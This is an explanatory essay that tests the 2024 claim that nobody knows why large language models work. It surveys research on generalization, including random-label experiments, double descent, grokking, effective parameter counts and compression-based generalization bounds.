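# The claim that nobody knows why large language models work so well

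## What the March 2024 article claimed

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers make them by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, on a very large amount of text until it predicts well how a text continues. The finished model can translate, answer questions and solve mathematical problems even though developers do not write rules of grammar or arithmetic into it, which raises the question of why this training works so well.

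On 4 March 2024, MIT Technology Review published *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why*, by the journalist Will Douglas Heaven. The body of the article keeps the headline's qualifier "exactly" but extends the claim from large language models to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, on which nearly all current AI rests. It also extends the claim from why to how, saying that for all the success of deep learning, "nobody knows exactly how—or why—it works".

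### Parameters, training and overfitting

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in a model. A straight line on a chart has two, its slope and its height. The largest models of early 2024 had up to a trillion, according to Heaven. To train a model, a program starts with random parameter values, measures the model's error on a set of examples, slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Each step replaces the parameters $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the error on the training examples, $\nabla L$ is how fast the error changes as each parameter changes, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

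For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, and the error is the average of $-\log p$, which is large when the model gives the right tokens low probabilities. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, consists only of this next-token prediction. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining a model with 32 billion parameters on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 44 of roughly 56 days of work. Shorter stages followed, using smaller and more carefully chosen data to improve skills such as step-by-step reasoning.

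Developers want low error on the training examples only as a means to generalization, which is good performance on examples that were not in the training data. They measure it on examples they have held back. Heaven explains the difficulty with a chart of dots. A straight line through them will miss some. A wiggly line that connects every dot fits the training data perfectly but does badly on new dots, which statisticians call overfitting.

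A polynomial curve with ten parameters can pass through any ten dots at different positions along the horizontal axis. If the dots include measurement errors, the curve reproduces those errors, and it may swing far from any sensible value between the dots. A perfect fit is no evidence that the curve has captured a real pattern, because ten parameters would have fitted ten random dots just as well.

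### Three meanings of "how it works"

"How it works" can mean how people build and train a network, what the trained network computes, or why training produces a network that does well on new examples. Researchers understand these three things to different degrees.

Researchers know how to build and train a network down to the last line of code. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines suffice to define a network that can learn to recognize objects, and that students learn what those lines do in ordinary courses. Language models are no exception. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fitted everything needed to train and run a small one into 200 lines of Python, and remarked that the rest "is just efficiency". (*MicroGPT Demystifying LLMs*, a short guide to the file, dates it to 12 February 2026.)

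Full-sized models can be just as open. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5* a Swiss family of models whose data, code, training recipes and final parameter values are all public. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, and the first version of the family learned from 15 trillion tokens. They acknowledge that the most capable models are proprietary, so outsiders do not know their recipes. The companies that made those models know the recipes but keep them as trade secrets.

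Explaining what a trained network computes is harder, and researchers can do it only in part. They can read every parameter and follow every multiplication, but that is not an explanation. Lillicrap and Kording observe that nobody could say how a network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the numbers.

Lillicrap and Kording's diagnosis is that a network that handles ordinary images or language may have no description short enough for a person to grasp, though they leave open that someone will find one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. No comparable set of rules is known for Go, and a network that plays Go well has to hold much of the game's complexity in its parameters. An image or language network has to hold a great many facts about the world, most of which do not follow from any simple rule.

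Since then, mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to identify the computations inside trained networks, has made some progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers have identified procedures that language models use to retrieve relevant words from earlier in a sentence, recognize the grammatical function of certain words and do simple arithmetic. They have also found models that use different procedures for slight variations of one task, for no apparent reason, and models with many separate clusters of components that do the same job.

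Heaven's article is mostly about why training produces neural networks that generalize. His wording is close to that of an earlier Nautilus article, *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, which said of neural networks that "Nobody knows quite how they work", but that statement was about what happens inside trained networks.

The update rule above explains why error on the training examples falls, but not why the model does well on examples it has never seen. Large networks are often overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit every training example exactly. A huge number of different parameter settings would therefore fit the data equally well, and many of them would be useless on anything new. Training somehow ends at a good one. Even a complete account of the computation inside a finished network would leave part of this unexplained, since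 it would describe the solution but not why training reached it instead of a bad one.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that "nothing about the learning process is hidden", and that an experimenter can record every parameter at every step. But they say the process is hard to explain because its parts interact in nonlinear ways across an enormous number of dimensions, and because the data have so far resisted any simple description. Although they are optimistic about theory, they say that no unified scientific framework yet explains why or how neural networks come to perform so well.

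### The argument of the article

Heaven opens with grokking, an accidental finding at OpenAI in which models began solving new sums long after they had memorized the ones in their training data. Heaven then argues that the field has advanced by trial and error, with researchers copying what had worked for others and adding tricks of their own. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple, had assumed as a student that scientists first worked out theories and then built models from them. Zhou's teachers explained how to train a model and showed the results, but Zhou was told there were no good answers about why the training produced those results. Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, likened the researchers' recipes to alchemy and said that some of the usual tricks are important and some probably are not.

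This part of the case is solid. Simon and colleagues, writing two years later, also say that the methods came largely from trial and error and that theory has little role in daily practice. But this history shows only that people didn't need to understand the models to build them, since theory can catch up after a technology already works.

Heaven then contrasts the models with textbook statistics. A model with more parameters can more easily fit a wiggly curve through every data point. As models grow, their error on new data should therefore fall at first, while they are still too simple for the data, and then rise as they begin to overfit. Plotted against model size, the error forms a U, with the best model at the bottom. On this view, a model with a trillion parameters should perform very badly.

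Experiments appeared to contradict the prediction. Belkin and colleagues reported in 2018 that, as certain models grew, error fell, rose and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent, and Barak and coauthors found a year later that it was more common than many had thought. (Heaven gives this the name "benign overfitting", which strictly means something narrower: fitting noisy training data perfectly while still predicting new data well.)

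Belkin tentatively suggests, in the spirit of Occam's razor, that the smoothest curve through all the dots often generalizes best. A bigger model can produce more such curves, so it would be more likely to include a smooth one. If that is right, the chart with the wiggly line is misleading in one respect, because a line can pass through every dot without being wiggly.

The article then turns to a second puzzle. Belkin says that the theory seemed to cover the basics until people built models that could speak 100 languages. These models are transformers, a type of neural network suited to sequences such as the words of a sentence. Belkin thinks that at heart they do more or less what a Markov chain does, predicting the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Statisticians understand Markov chains well, but Belkin is shocked that this kind of prediction is enough to learn a language.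 Belkin suggests that language may have some hidden mathematical pattern that the models exploit, but calls the idea pure speculation.

The two puzzles deserve separate treatment because explaining one could leave the other unexplained. The first is that some measurements seem to contradict a definite prediction, the U-shaped curve. Anyone can study this with small models and simple data. The second is that no theory could have shown in advance that next-word prediction would lead to fluent language. Fitting smooth curves through dots does not obviously help with that. Most of the article's experimental evidence bears on the first puzzle, while its most emphatic quotations are about the second.

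Finally, Heaven argues that no agreed theory explains why large language models work so well. Large models are too complex to study directly, so Belkin, Zhou and others experiment on smaller and older kinds of model that they understand better. Heaven notes that their conclusions may not hold for large models, since much of the strange behaviour may come from complexity that the smaller ones lack.

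### How far the researchers agreed

Heaven quotes seven researchers, a small sample chosen by a journalist, and several were already known for their work on the puzzles in question. None claims to have a full explanation, but they describe what remains unexplained in noticeably different terms.

Belkin says that theoretical analysis is very far from explaining what the models can do, and he calls their ability to learn language "very mysterious". Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to OpenAI, compares the field to physics at the start of the twentieth century, when experiments kept producing results that nobody fully understood.

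Barak also gives the article's most striking example of generalization. Barak finds it unremarkable that a model trained on mathematics problems in English can solve new problems in English. The "magic" is that it can learn the mathematics in English, then see some French literature, and from that solve problems in French. Barak calls this "beyond what statistics can tell you about", a description with a sound technical basis. The standard theory of generalization assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, which is not true of French problems when the training problems are in English. The theory therefore neither predicts the result nor rules it out. The example is weak evidence, since the article cites no experiment for it and the pretraining text may well include mathematics in French. It is more useful as an illustration of the kind of ability that a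 theory would have to cover.

Daniel Hsu of Columbia University, who has coauthored work with Belkin on double descent, said that intuition has improved but a real explanation of why neural networks behave so unexpectedly is still far off. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* in 2016 and republished it in 2021 with "(Still)" added to the title. Asked whether the title was still true in 2024, Zhang answered "Kind of yes and no". Zhang said there had been a lot of progress, but probably more new questions had come up than had been resolved.

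The article is more qualified than its headline. Belkin's first quoted words are "Obviously, we're not completely ignorant", and the later remark that "we understand nothing at all" comes with a laugh and refers to models that work in 100 languages. Alicia Curth, a statistician at Cambridge who argues that double descent is an artefact of how researchers measure a model's complexity, disagrees with the framing. Curth accepts that much about large models remains unexplained, but holds that the mathematics needed to explain what happens as they grow already exists and still has to be applied, so the gap is not a failure of statistics.

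With these qualifications, "nobody knows exactly why" is a fair summary of what the seven said about generalization. The "how" in Heaven's sentence is more likely to mislead, because readers may wrongly take it to mean that engineers do not know how they build or train the models. In Zhou's recollection, the "how" was precisely what the teachers could teach.

### The companion newsletter

On the same day, the magazine sent out an issue of its newsletter, The Algorithm, about Heaven's feature. The issue's title, *Nobody knows how AI works* (Heikkilä, 2024), drops "exactly" and "why" and keeps "how", the most doubtful part of the claim. The text restores the qualification in a sentence that closely follows Heaven's own.

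Melissa Heikkilä, however, writes in the newsletter that recent failures of AI products happened because nobody knows exactly how or why deep learning works. Heaven's article does not make that causal claim. Heikkilä's examples include a chatbot that invented a refund policy for Air Canada and a Google image generator that refused to depict white people. The image generator fits her explanation badly, since by her own account Google had been trying to make its output less biased and the attempt backfired. A theory of why large networks avoid overfitting would not obviously have prevented that.

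Barak's comparison with physics also changes slightly. The feature's version is about surprising experiments that still await an explanation, while Heikkilä describes the same period as when Einstein came up with the theory of relativity.

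## The experiments behind the claim, 2016 to 2023

Textbooks warn that models flexible enough to fit noise can overfit. An experiment in 2016 showed that large neural networks are that flexible in practice, not just by parameter count.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every training label in standard picture collections with a random one. They then trained ordinary image-recognition networks without changing the training settings. The networks could do well only by memorizing the random labels, and they did. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training pictures in 1,000 categories, one network reached 95.2% accuracy on the randomly labelled training pictures. It scored 0.11% on new pictures, no better than guessing.

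The same network, trained on the true labels, got 59.8% of new pictures right. Neither run used explicit regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions. A common one is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Turning on all the regularization raised the score on new pictures to 77.8%. But the network did about 600 times better than chance without it, and with two of these techniques on, it could still fit 91% of the random labels.

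These results are a problem for a whole family of theoretical guarantees. A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on a model's expected error on new data, and the classical ones have roughly the form

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + C,$$

where $C$ depends on the number of examples and on how rich a set of functions the model could represent. One standard measure of richness, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best available function at fitting coin-flip labels:

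$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right],\qquad \sigma_i=\pm 1 \text{ at random}.$$

Rademacher complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for a model that can fit any labels, and Zhang and colleagues had shown that their networks could nearly do this.

The network, the pictures and the number of examples were the same in both runs, so $C$ is the same too. With random labels, test error exceeded training error by 95 percentage points, so $C$ must be at least 0.95. For the true labels, the bound therefore guarantees only that the error will be below about 96%, while the actual error was 40%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues in reverse that if the networks' effective range of functions were simple, random labels should have caused high training error, and they did not.

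A 40% error is not impressive for a network that had fitted 99.5% of its training pictures. The contrast between true and random labels is clearer on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. A small network's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. The experiment does not rule out bounds based on the particular solution training finds, rather than on everything the network could have represented.

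### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error on both sides of the interpolation threshold, the point at which a model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. In one experiment they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with a weighted sum of randomly chosen wave-like functions, adjusting only the weights. As they added functions, the test error followed the U-shaped curve, falling and then rising to a sharp peak at 10,000 functions, one per image, where the model could not classify new digits at all. With still more functions, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum.

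Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for small neural networks, for random forests (averages of many decision trees) and for boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. They named the pattern double descent, but *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites earlier examples in physics journals, by Vallet and colleagues in 1989 and Opper and colleagues in 1990. Belkin and colleagues suggest that others overlooked the pattern because classical statistics mostly used a small, fixed set of features, and because people training neural networks usually stopped once the test error stopped improving, which hides the peak.

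Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in modern networks, including image networks and translation transformers. They found it in model size and also in training time, where the test error of a large network could fall, rise and fall again. More data could also make results worse, and some of the translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. A larger training set takes a larger model to fit, so the peak in test error moves towards larger models and can reach a model that was previously past it.

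To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. They expect problems when that number is close to the number of examples used in training. They call the hypothesis informal because they have no principled way to specify how near zero the error must be, or how close the two numbers must be for problems to arise.

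The effect also depends on conditions, and was strongest when the researchers had deliberately mislabeled some of the training data. With correct labels, the CIFAR-10 networks showed a plateau instead of a peak, although a peak appeared on a similar dataset with 100 categories. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the work, specifies that the effect appears without early stopping or regularization. Double descent does occur in deep networks, but someone following normal practice might never see it.

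### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression produces the same peak, and its whole curve can be calculated. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) consider $n$ data points with $p$ features each. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the true weights have squared length $r^2$. In the simplest version, the features are independent and on the same scale.

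If $p$ is less than $n$, ordinary least squares gives one best set of weights. If $p$ is greater than $n$, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and the method takes the one with the smallest length, called the minimum-norm solution. The excess error is the average squared distance between the prediction for a new point and its true value without noise. For large $n$ and $p$ it depends only on $\sigma^2$, $r^2$ and the ratio $\gamma = p/n$:

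$$R(\gamma)=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \gamma<1,\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right)+\sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{\gamma-1} & \gamma>1.\end{cases}$$

With $\sigma^2=1$ and $r^2=5$, this gives:

| Parameters per data point | Error from noise | Error from missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
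| 10 | 0.11 | 4.5 | 4.61 |

The peak is in the noise column, and an example with a single data point shows its cause. Suppose the only feature has value 0.1 and the noise in the outcome is 1. Only one weight fits the point exactly, and the noise shifts it by 1/0.1, or 10. Now add a second feature with value 1. Many pairs of weights fit, and in the pair with the smallest norm, the noise causes an error of length about 1. With as many parameters as data points, some combination of features is almost always as badly measured as the lone feature was, and an exact fit greatly amplifies the noise along that combination. Extra features let the minimum-norm solution spread the noise across more weights, which reduces the total error.

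The missed signal grows because $n$ data points can determine the weights in only $n$ directions out of $p$. The minimum-norm solution sets the weights to zero in the remaining directions, so it misses a share $1-1/\gamma$ of the signal.

In this example, the error in the second descent never falls as low as the small model's. Its lowest value past the threshold is about 3.5, at 1.8 parameters per data point, compared with 1 for the small model, which has half a parameter per data point. After that the error climbs towards 5, the error from predicting zero every time. Hastie and colleagues show that the large model can have the lower error under other assumptions about the data. For instance, if many features are noisy readings of a few underlying quantities, each new feature adds information about those quantities, and the error can keep falling.

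Gradient descent, the step-by-step training method described earlier, automatically follows the minimum-norm rule in linear regression if the weights start at zero, so the rule is less arbitrary than it may look. This is an example of inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Belkin and colleagues think something similar happens in neural networks. When they fitted ten points with 40 random features and then with 4,000, the scaled length of the weights fell from about 695 to about 159, and the curve through the points became visibly smoother. Windows on Theory's *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a blog post on the Nakkiran experiments, gives a simpler example in which a polynomial of degree 1,000, fitted by gradient descent, passes through every training point and still stays close to the true curve.

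This explanation has two limits. Zhang and colleagues found that the length of a solution does not reliably predict performance across models. Preprocessing some images of digits raised the length of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390, yet halved the test error. Hastie and colleagues say that their link between linear regression and neural networks holds only when training barely changes the parameters from their starting values. Networks normally learn their own features, whereas the regression uses features fixed in advance.

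### Benign overfitting is something else

Double descent is the shape of a curve traced by many models. Heaven's article calls it benign overfitting, but that term refers to a property of a single fitted model.

The regression example shows double descent without benign overfitting. Its error descends twice, but the model with two parameters per data point fits all the noise and, as a result, has 3.5 times the error of the small model. Overfitting can be benign in other settings. Hastie and colleagues credit two 2020 papers, one by Bartlett and colleagues and one by Kobak and colleagues, with showing that the minimum-norm solution can be optimal or nearly so when the signal lines up suitably with the main directions of variation in the data. Zhang and colleagues' image networks fell between these cases. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted every one of them and still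 did better than chance on new pictures, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

### Counting effective parameters

A curve with two descents contradicts the textbook U-shaped curve only if the horizontal axis measures complexity. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (NeurIPS 2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that the number of parameters often does not measure complexity. Curth's objection in Heaven's article is based on this paper.

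Curth and colleagues' clearest case is an experiment with decision trees by Belkin and colleagues. A tree sorts examples into groups called leaves, and more leaves mean a closer fit. Once each leaf holds only one kind of example, growing the tree further doesn't help, so Belkin and colleagues added parameters by averaging more and more full-grown trees. The horizontal axis of their graph therefore switches from the size of one tree to the number of trees, and the second descent in error begins exactly at the switch. When Curth and colleagues varied each quantity separately, the error followed an ordinary U or declined steadily. They could move the peak or remove it by switching earlier.

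In linear regression, the switch is harder to see. Up to $n$ features, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond $n$, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to fitting exactly $n$ weights to $n$ combined features, and more raw features only improve the combinations.

Curth and colleagues then replace the raw count with an effective one. All these methods predict by taking a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If $s(x)$ is the list of weights used for input $x$, the effective number of parameters over $m$ inputs is

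$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert s(x_j)\rVert^2 .$$

With 10,000 training examples, a method that copies the outcome of the nearest example has 10,000 effective parameters, and one that averages the nearest 100 has 100. The effective number of parameters, measured on new inputs, stops rising at the switch and then falls. When test error is plotted against this number, the curve is U-shaped again.

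For trees, boosting and linear regression, this removes the contradiction with the textbook. Curth and colleagues deliberately left out deep networks and call the extension a non-trivial direction for future research. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) took a step in that direction with a one-hidden-layer network trained to tell cats from dogs. Past the interpolation threshold, the network's effective parameter counts on training and test pictures diverged. Even where the U-shape returns, the effective parameter count describes how much averaging a method ends up doing, but doesn't explain why training a large network should lead to a solution with a low count.

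### Grokking

Double descent can occur during training, and grokking looks like an extreme version of that. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, and the model was trained on half of the table and had to work out the rest. The model was tiny compared with a large language model, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

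The model fitted the half of the table it was trained on almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing before 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to get the other half right. Power and colleagues turned off weight decay in this run to show how late generalization can come. With weight decay, the models needed less than half as much data to generalize as with most of the alternatives.

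The delay also depended on the amount of training data. Grokking typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the model to generalize. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together. In one task, when the model saw 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. For some tables, such as the one for $x^3+xy^2+y$, the models memorized the training data but never generalized.

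Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such model was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 on 30% of all pairs of numbers. It quickly memorized them and generalized after around 10,000 passes through the data. Modular addition works like a clock, on which five hours after nine is two, and the model had found a version of this:

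1. It turns each number $a$ into a position on a circle, given by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$.
2. It combines the positions of $a$ and $b$ using the identity $\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. For every possible answer $c$ it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the correct sum.
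4. It adds up the results for several values of $k$ and picks the highest total.

The last step matters because, for any single frequency $k$, some wrong answer scores about 0.998. Which wrong answers score highly depends on $k$, but the right answer always scores highest. The model relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed these, and improved slightly when they removed all the others. This is strong evidence because they described the network and also predicted the effect of changing it.

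Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present in the model at any point in training, and they divided training into three phases. During memorization, the model fits the training pairs without the circular method. During circuit formation, the circular method grows steadily while test accuracy stays low. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers. The sudden jump comes at the end of a gradual change inside the model.

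*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, explains the timing as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Memorizing requires larger parameters as the number of examples grows, while a general rule requires the same size however many examples it covers. Weight decay penalizes large parameters, so with enough data it favours the rule. In 2023, Varma and colleagues used this account to predict that a model that had generalized could return to memorizing if they continued training it on too little data, and they then observed this in experiments.

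The review also reports that researchers can induce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial parameters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) showed this in *Omnigrok*, producing grokking on images, language and molecules and eliminating it on arithmetic-type tasks. They found that training error is low whenever the parameters are large enough, but test error is low only in a narrower range of sizes. A network whose initial parameters are too large can therefore fit its training data immediately but take a long time to reach the range where it generalizes.

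Neither account explains every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularization, but the most famous run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) also found grokking in linear regression, which has no competing circuits.

### One phenomenon or two

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) propose in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* that both effects have the same cause, an idea they had presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. In their model, a network learns three kinds of pattern at different speeds. It first learns rules of thumb that generalize well, then memorized details that generalize badly. The slowest pattern to be learned generalizes well and eventually predominates because the network's inductive bias favours it. If the rules of thumb are useful, test error falls, rises as the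 network memorizes, and falls again, which is double descent. If they are nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, test accuracy stays near chance and then rises sharply, which is grokking.

A model with this many adjustable curves could fit many shapes, so the fit proves little. A better test is the researchers' prediction that grokking should also appear as networks get larger, with training time held fixed. They trained transformers of different sizes on division modulo 97 and found that it did. But the model assumes that the slow pattern eventually dominates and does not explain why.

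*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) gives a rival unified explanation based on competing circuits, in which double descent appears only when training data are scarce enough. *Telescoping Lens* suggests instead that grokking may be the moment when a model's overfitting becomes benign. Researchers have not settled on any of these explanations. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) reviews several such proposals and concludes that the mechanism behind double descent in deep networks is not fully understood.

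## Researchers' replies and the state of theory, 2024 to 2026

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of overparameterized models need no new explanation, because statisticians have had a suitable one for decades. Wilson rejects the conclusion Zhang and colleagues drew from their random-label experiment, that understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization.

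### Flexible models that prefer simple answers

The usual way to prevent overfitting is to restrict the model, for instance by allowing only straight lines. Wilson would allow any curve but make complicated ones cost more, and calls this a soft inductive bias. The main example is a polynomial $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x^j$ of high degree, fitted by minimizing

$$\text{misfit to the data}+\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2,\qquad \gamma>1.$$

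With $\gamma=2$, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on $x$, 1,024 on $x^{10}$ and about $10^{45}$ on $x^{150}$. If the data lie on a straight line, the good fit with the smallest penalty is that line, even for a polynomial with 151 parameters. If the data are pure noise and the misfit term carries enough weight, the polynomial uses the higher powers despite the penalty and fits the noise. It can therefore fit random values and still do well on data with a pattern, the same combination that seemed odd in neural networks.

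Wilson also fitted polynomials to between 10 and 100 points from three different curves. A degree-15 polynomial with growing penalties did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial on every curve and at every data size. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method for fitting smooth functions, reproduced Zhang and colleagues' results with partly random labels. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks. But a person wrote the preference for simplicity into the polynomial, whereas a network seems to acquire much of its preference without anyone specifying it.

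### A guarantee based on file size

Wilson's formal argument uses a generalization bound that depends on the particular model that training finds, which the random-label experiment had left as a possibility. Suppose the error on each example is between 0 and 1 and the $n$ examples are independent. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model $h$ satisfies

$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

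$P(h)$ is a weight assigned to each possible model before anyone looks at the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. The proof is short:

1. For a single model chosen in advance, the chance that its error on the examples is more than $t$ below its true error is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$.
2. Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for all possible models at once. The proof divides the permitted chance of failure $\delta$ among them, giving each a share $P(h)\delta$.
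3. Solving $e^{-2nt^2}=P(h)\delta$ for $t$ gives the square root above.

Wilson favours simple models by assigning a weight $P(h)$ of roughly $2^{-k}$ to a model $h$ that compresses to $k$ bits, so $\ln(1/P(h))$ is about $k\ln 2$. For a model of 1 million bits, that is about 693,000. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ adds only 3. With 10 million examples, the gap between test and training error is at most $\sqrt{693{,}000/20{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.19. With 100,000 examples, the formula gives 1.86, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. The calculation does not use the number of parameters.

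This bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. A random choice among ten categories takes about 3.3 bits to record, so a network that has memorized 50,000 random labels must hold about 166,000 bits, which puts the bound on the gap above 1. A network that has found a real pattern can be compressed much further. Wilson cites a 2022 result for a network with millions of parameters, which guaranteed with 95% confidence a test error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

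The bound does not explain why training should produce a compressible model. Wilson reports that larger networks, once trained, can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones, and calls the reason "a fascinating open question". One proposal is that adding parameters may increase the number of flat solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the error, faster than the number of bad ones. Training would then be more likely to end at a flat solution. In support, Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew parameters at random until a network fit its training data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as conventionally trained ones. This method is far too slow for practical use, but the result suggests that gradient descent is not the main reason training favors flat solutions.

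Simon and colleagues expect some version of the compression account to be right, but they say researchers still need to show how a network's structure and training produce the compression.

Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood. For example, it is unclear why neural networks are so efficient at learning their own features. Wilson is also surprised that a single transformer's abilities carry over so widely. A language model trained only to continue text can forecast time series about as well as models built for forecasting.

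### Bounds for language models

The simple bound does not apply to language models, because it assumes independent examples and the tokens in a document depend on one another. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) therefore treated whole documents as the independent examples. Its bounds were the first non-vacuous ones for language-model pretraining, meaning that they guaranteed better performance than random guessing. But a training set has far fewer documents than tokens, so the researchers had to compress their models more than a hundredfold, and the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text.

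*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counted tokens instead, using mathematics for sequences in which each item may depend on earlier ones. The method required only rounding each parameter to between 2 and 4 bits after training. On a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens, it gave non-vacuous bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which writes good text. At 2 bits per parameter, that model takes up about 140 billion bits, or roughly one bit for every nine tokens.

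The tradeoff is a narrower guarantee, which covers new next tokens only in contexts that occurred in the training text. Barak's example of the French mathematics problems is well outside its scope.

Lotfi and colleagues also found that as they compressed a model, it lost memorized facts sooner than the ability to recognize structured patterns, as one would expect if patterns take up less space. In another experiment, they compared GPT-2 models that could see only the last $k$ tokens with Markov chains limited to the same context. For large $k$, the GPT-2 models had much better bounds. Transformers evidently generalize better than Markov chains from the same amount of context, though Belkin may be right that the two do more or less the same job.

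Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, found that generalization bounds can improve as models grow. They tested models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that fixed ratio, larger models have no more parameters per token than smaller ones, but their errors vary less from token to token and they lose less accuracy when their parameters are rounded, so the bounds tighten.

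In their worked example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 3 bits per parameter, the average of $-\ln p$ is at most about 1.8 higher on new tokens than on the training data, where it is around 2. Random guessing gives about 11. In probabilities, the model typically gives the right token about a 1 in 7 chance on the training data, and the bound guarantees about 1 in 45 on new tokens, compared with 1 in 50,000 for guessing. The guarantee is meaningful but very loose, since the gap researchers measure is extremely small when a model passes over its data only a few times.

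### More tokens than parameters

Another possible reply to Heaven's article is that its main evidence, double descent and grokking, has little to do with language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, cite the article as a sign that excitement about such puzzles has reached the public, and argue that both phenomena are edge cases with little presence in real applications. Double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Researchers have mostly seen grokking on small algorithmic datasets, except where they induced it by enlarging the initial parameters.

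Jeffares and van der Schaar still want researchers to study these effects, which they consider useful stress tests for general theories. But they think explaining one effect in isolation may be worth no more than solving a puzzle.

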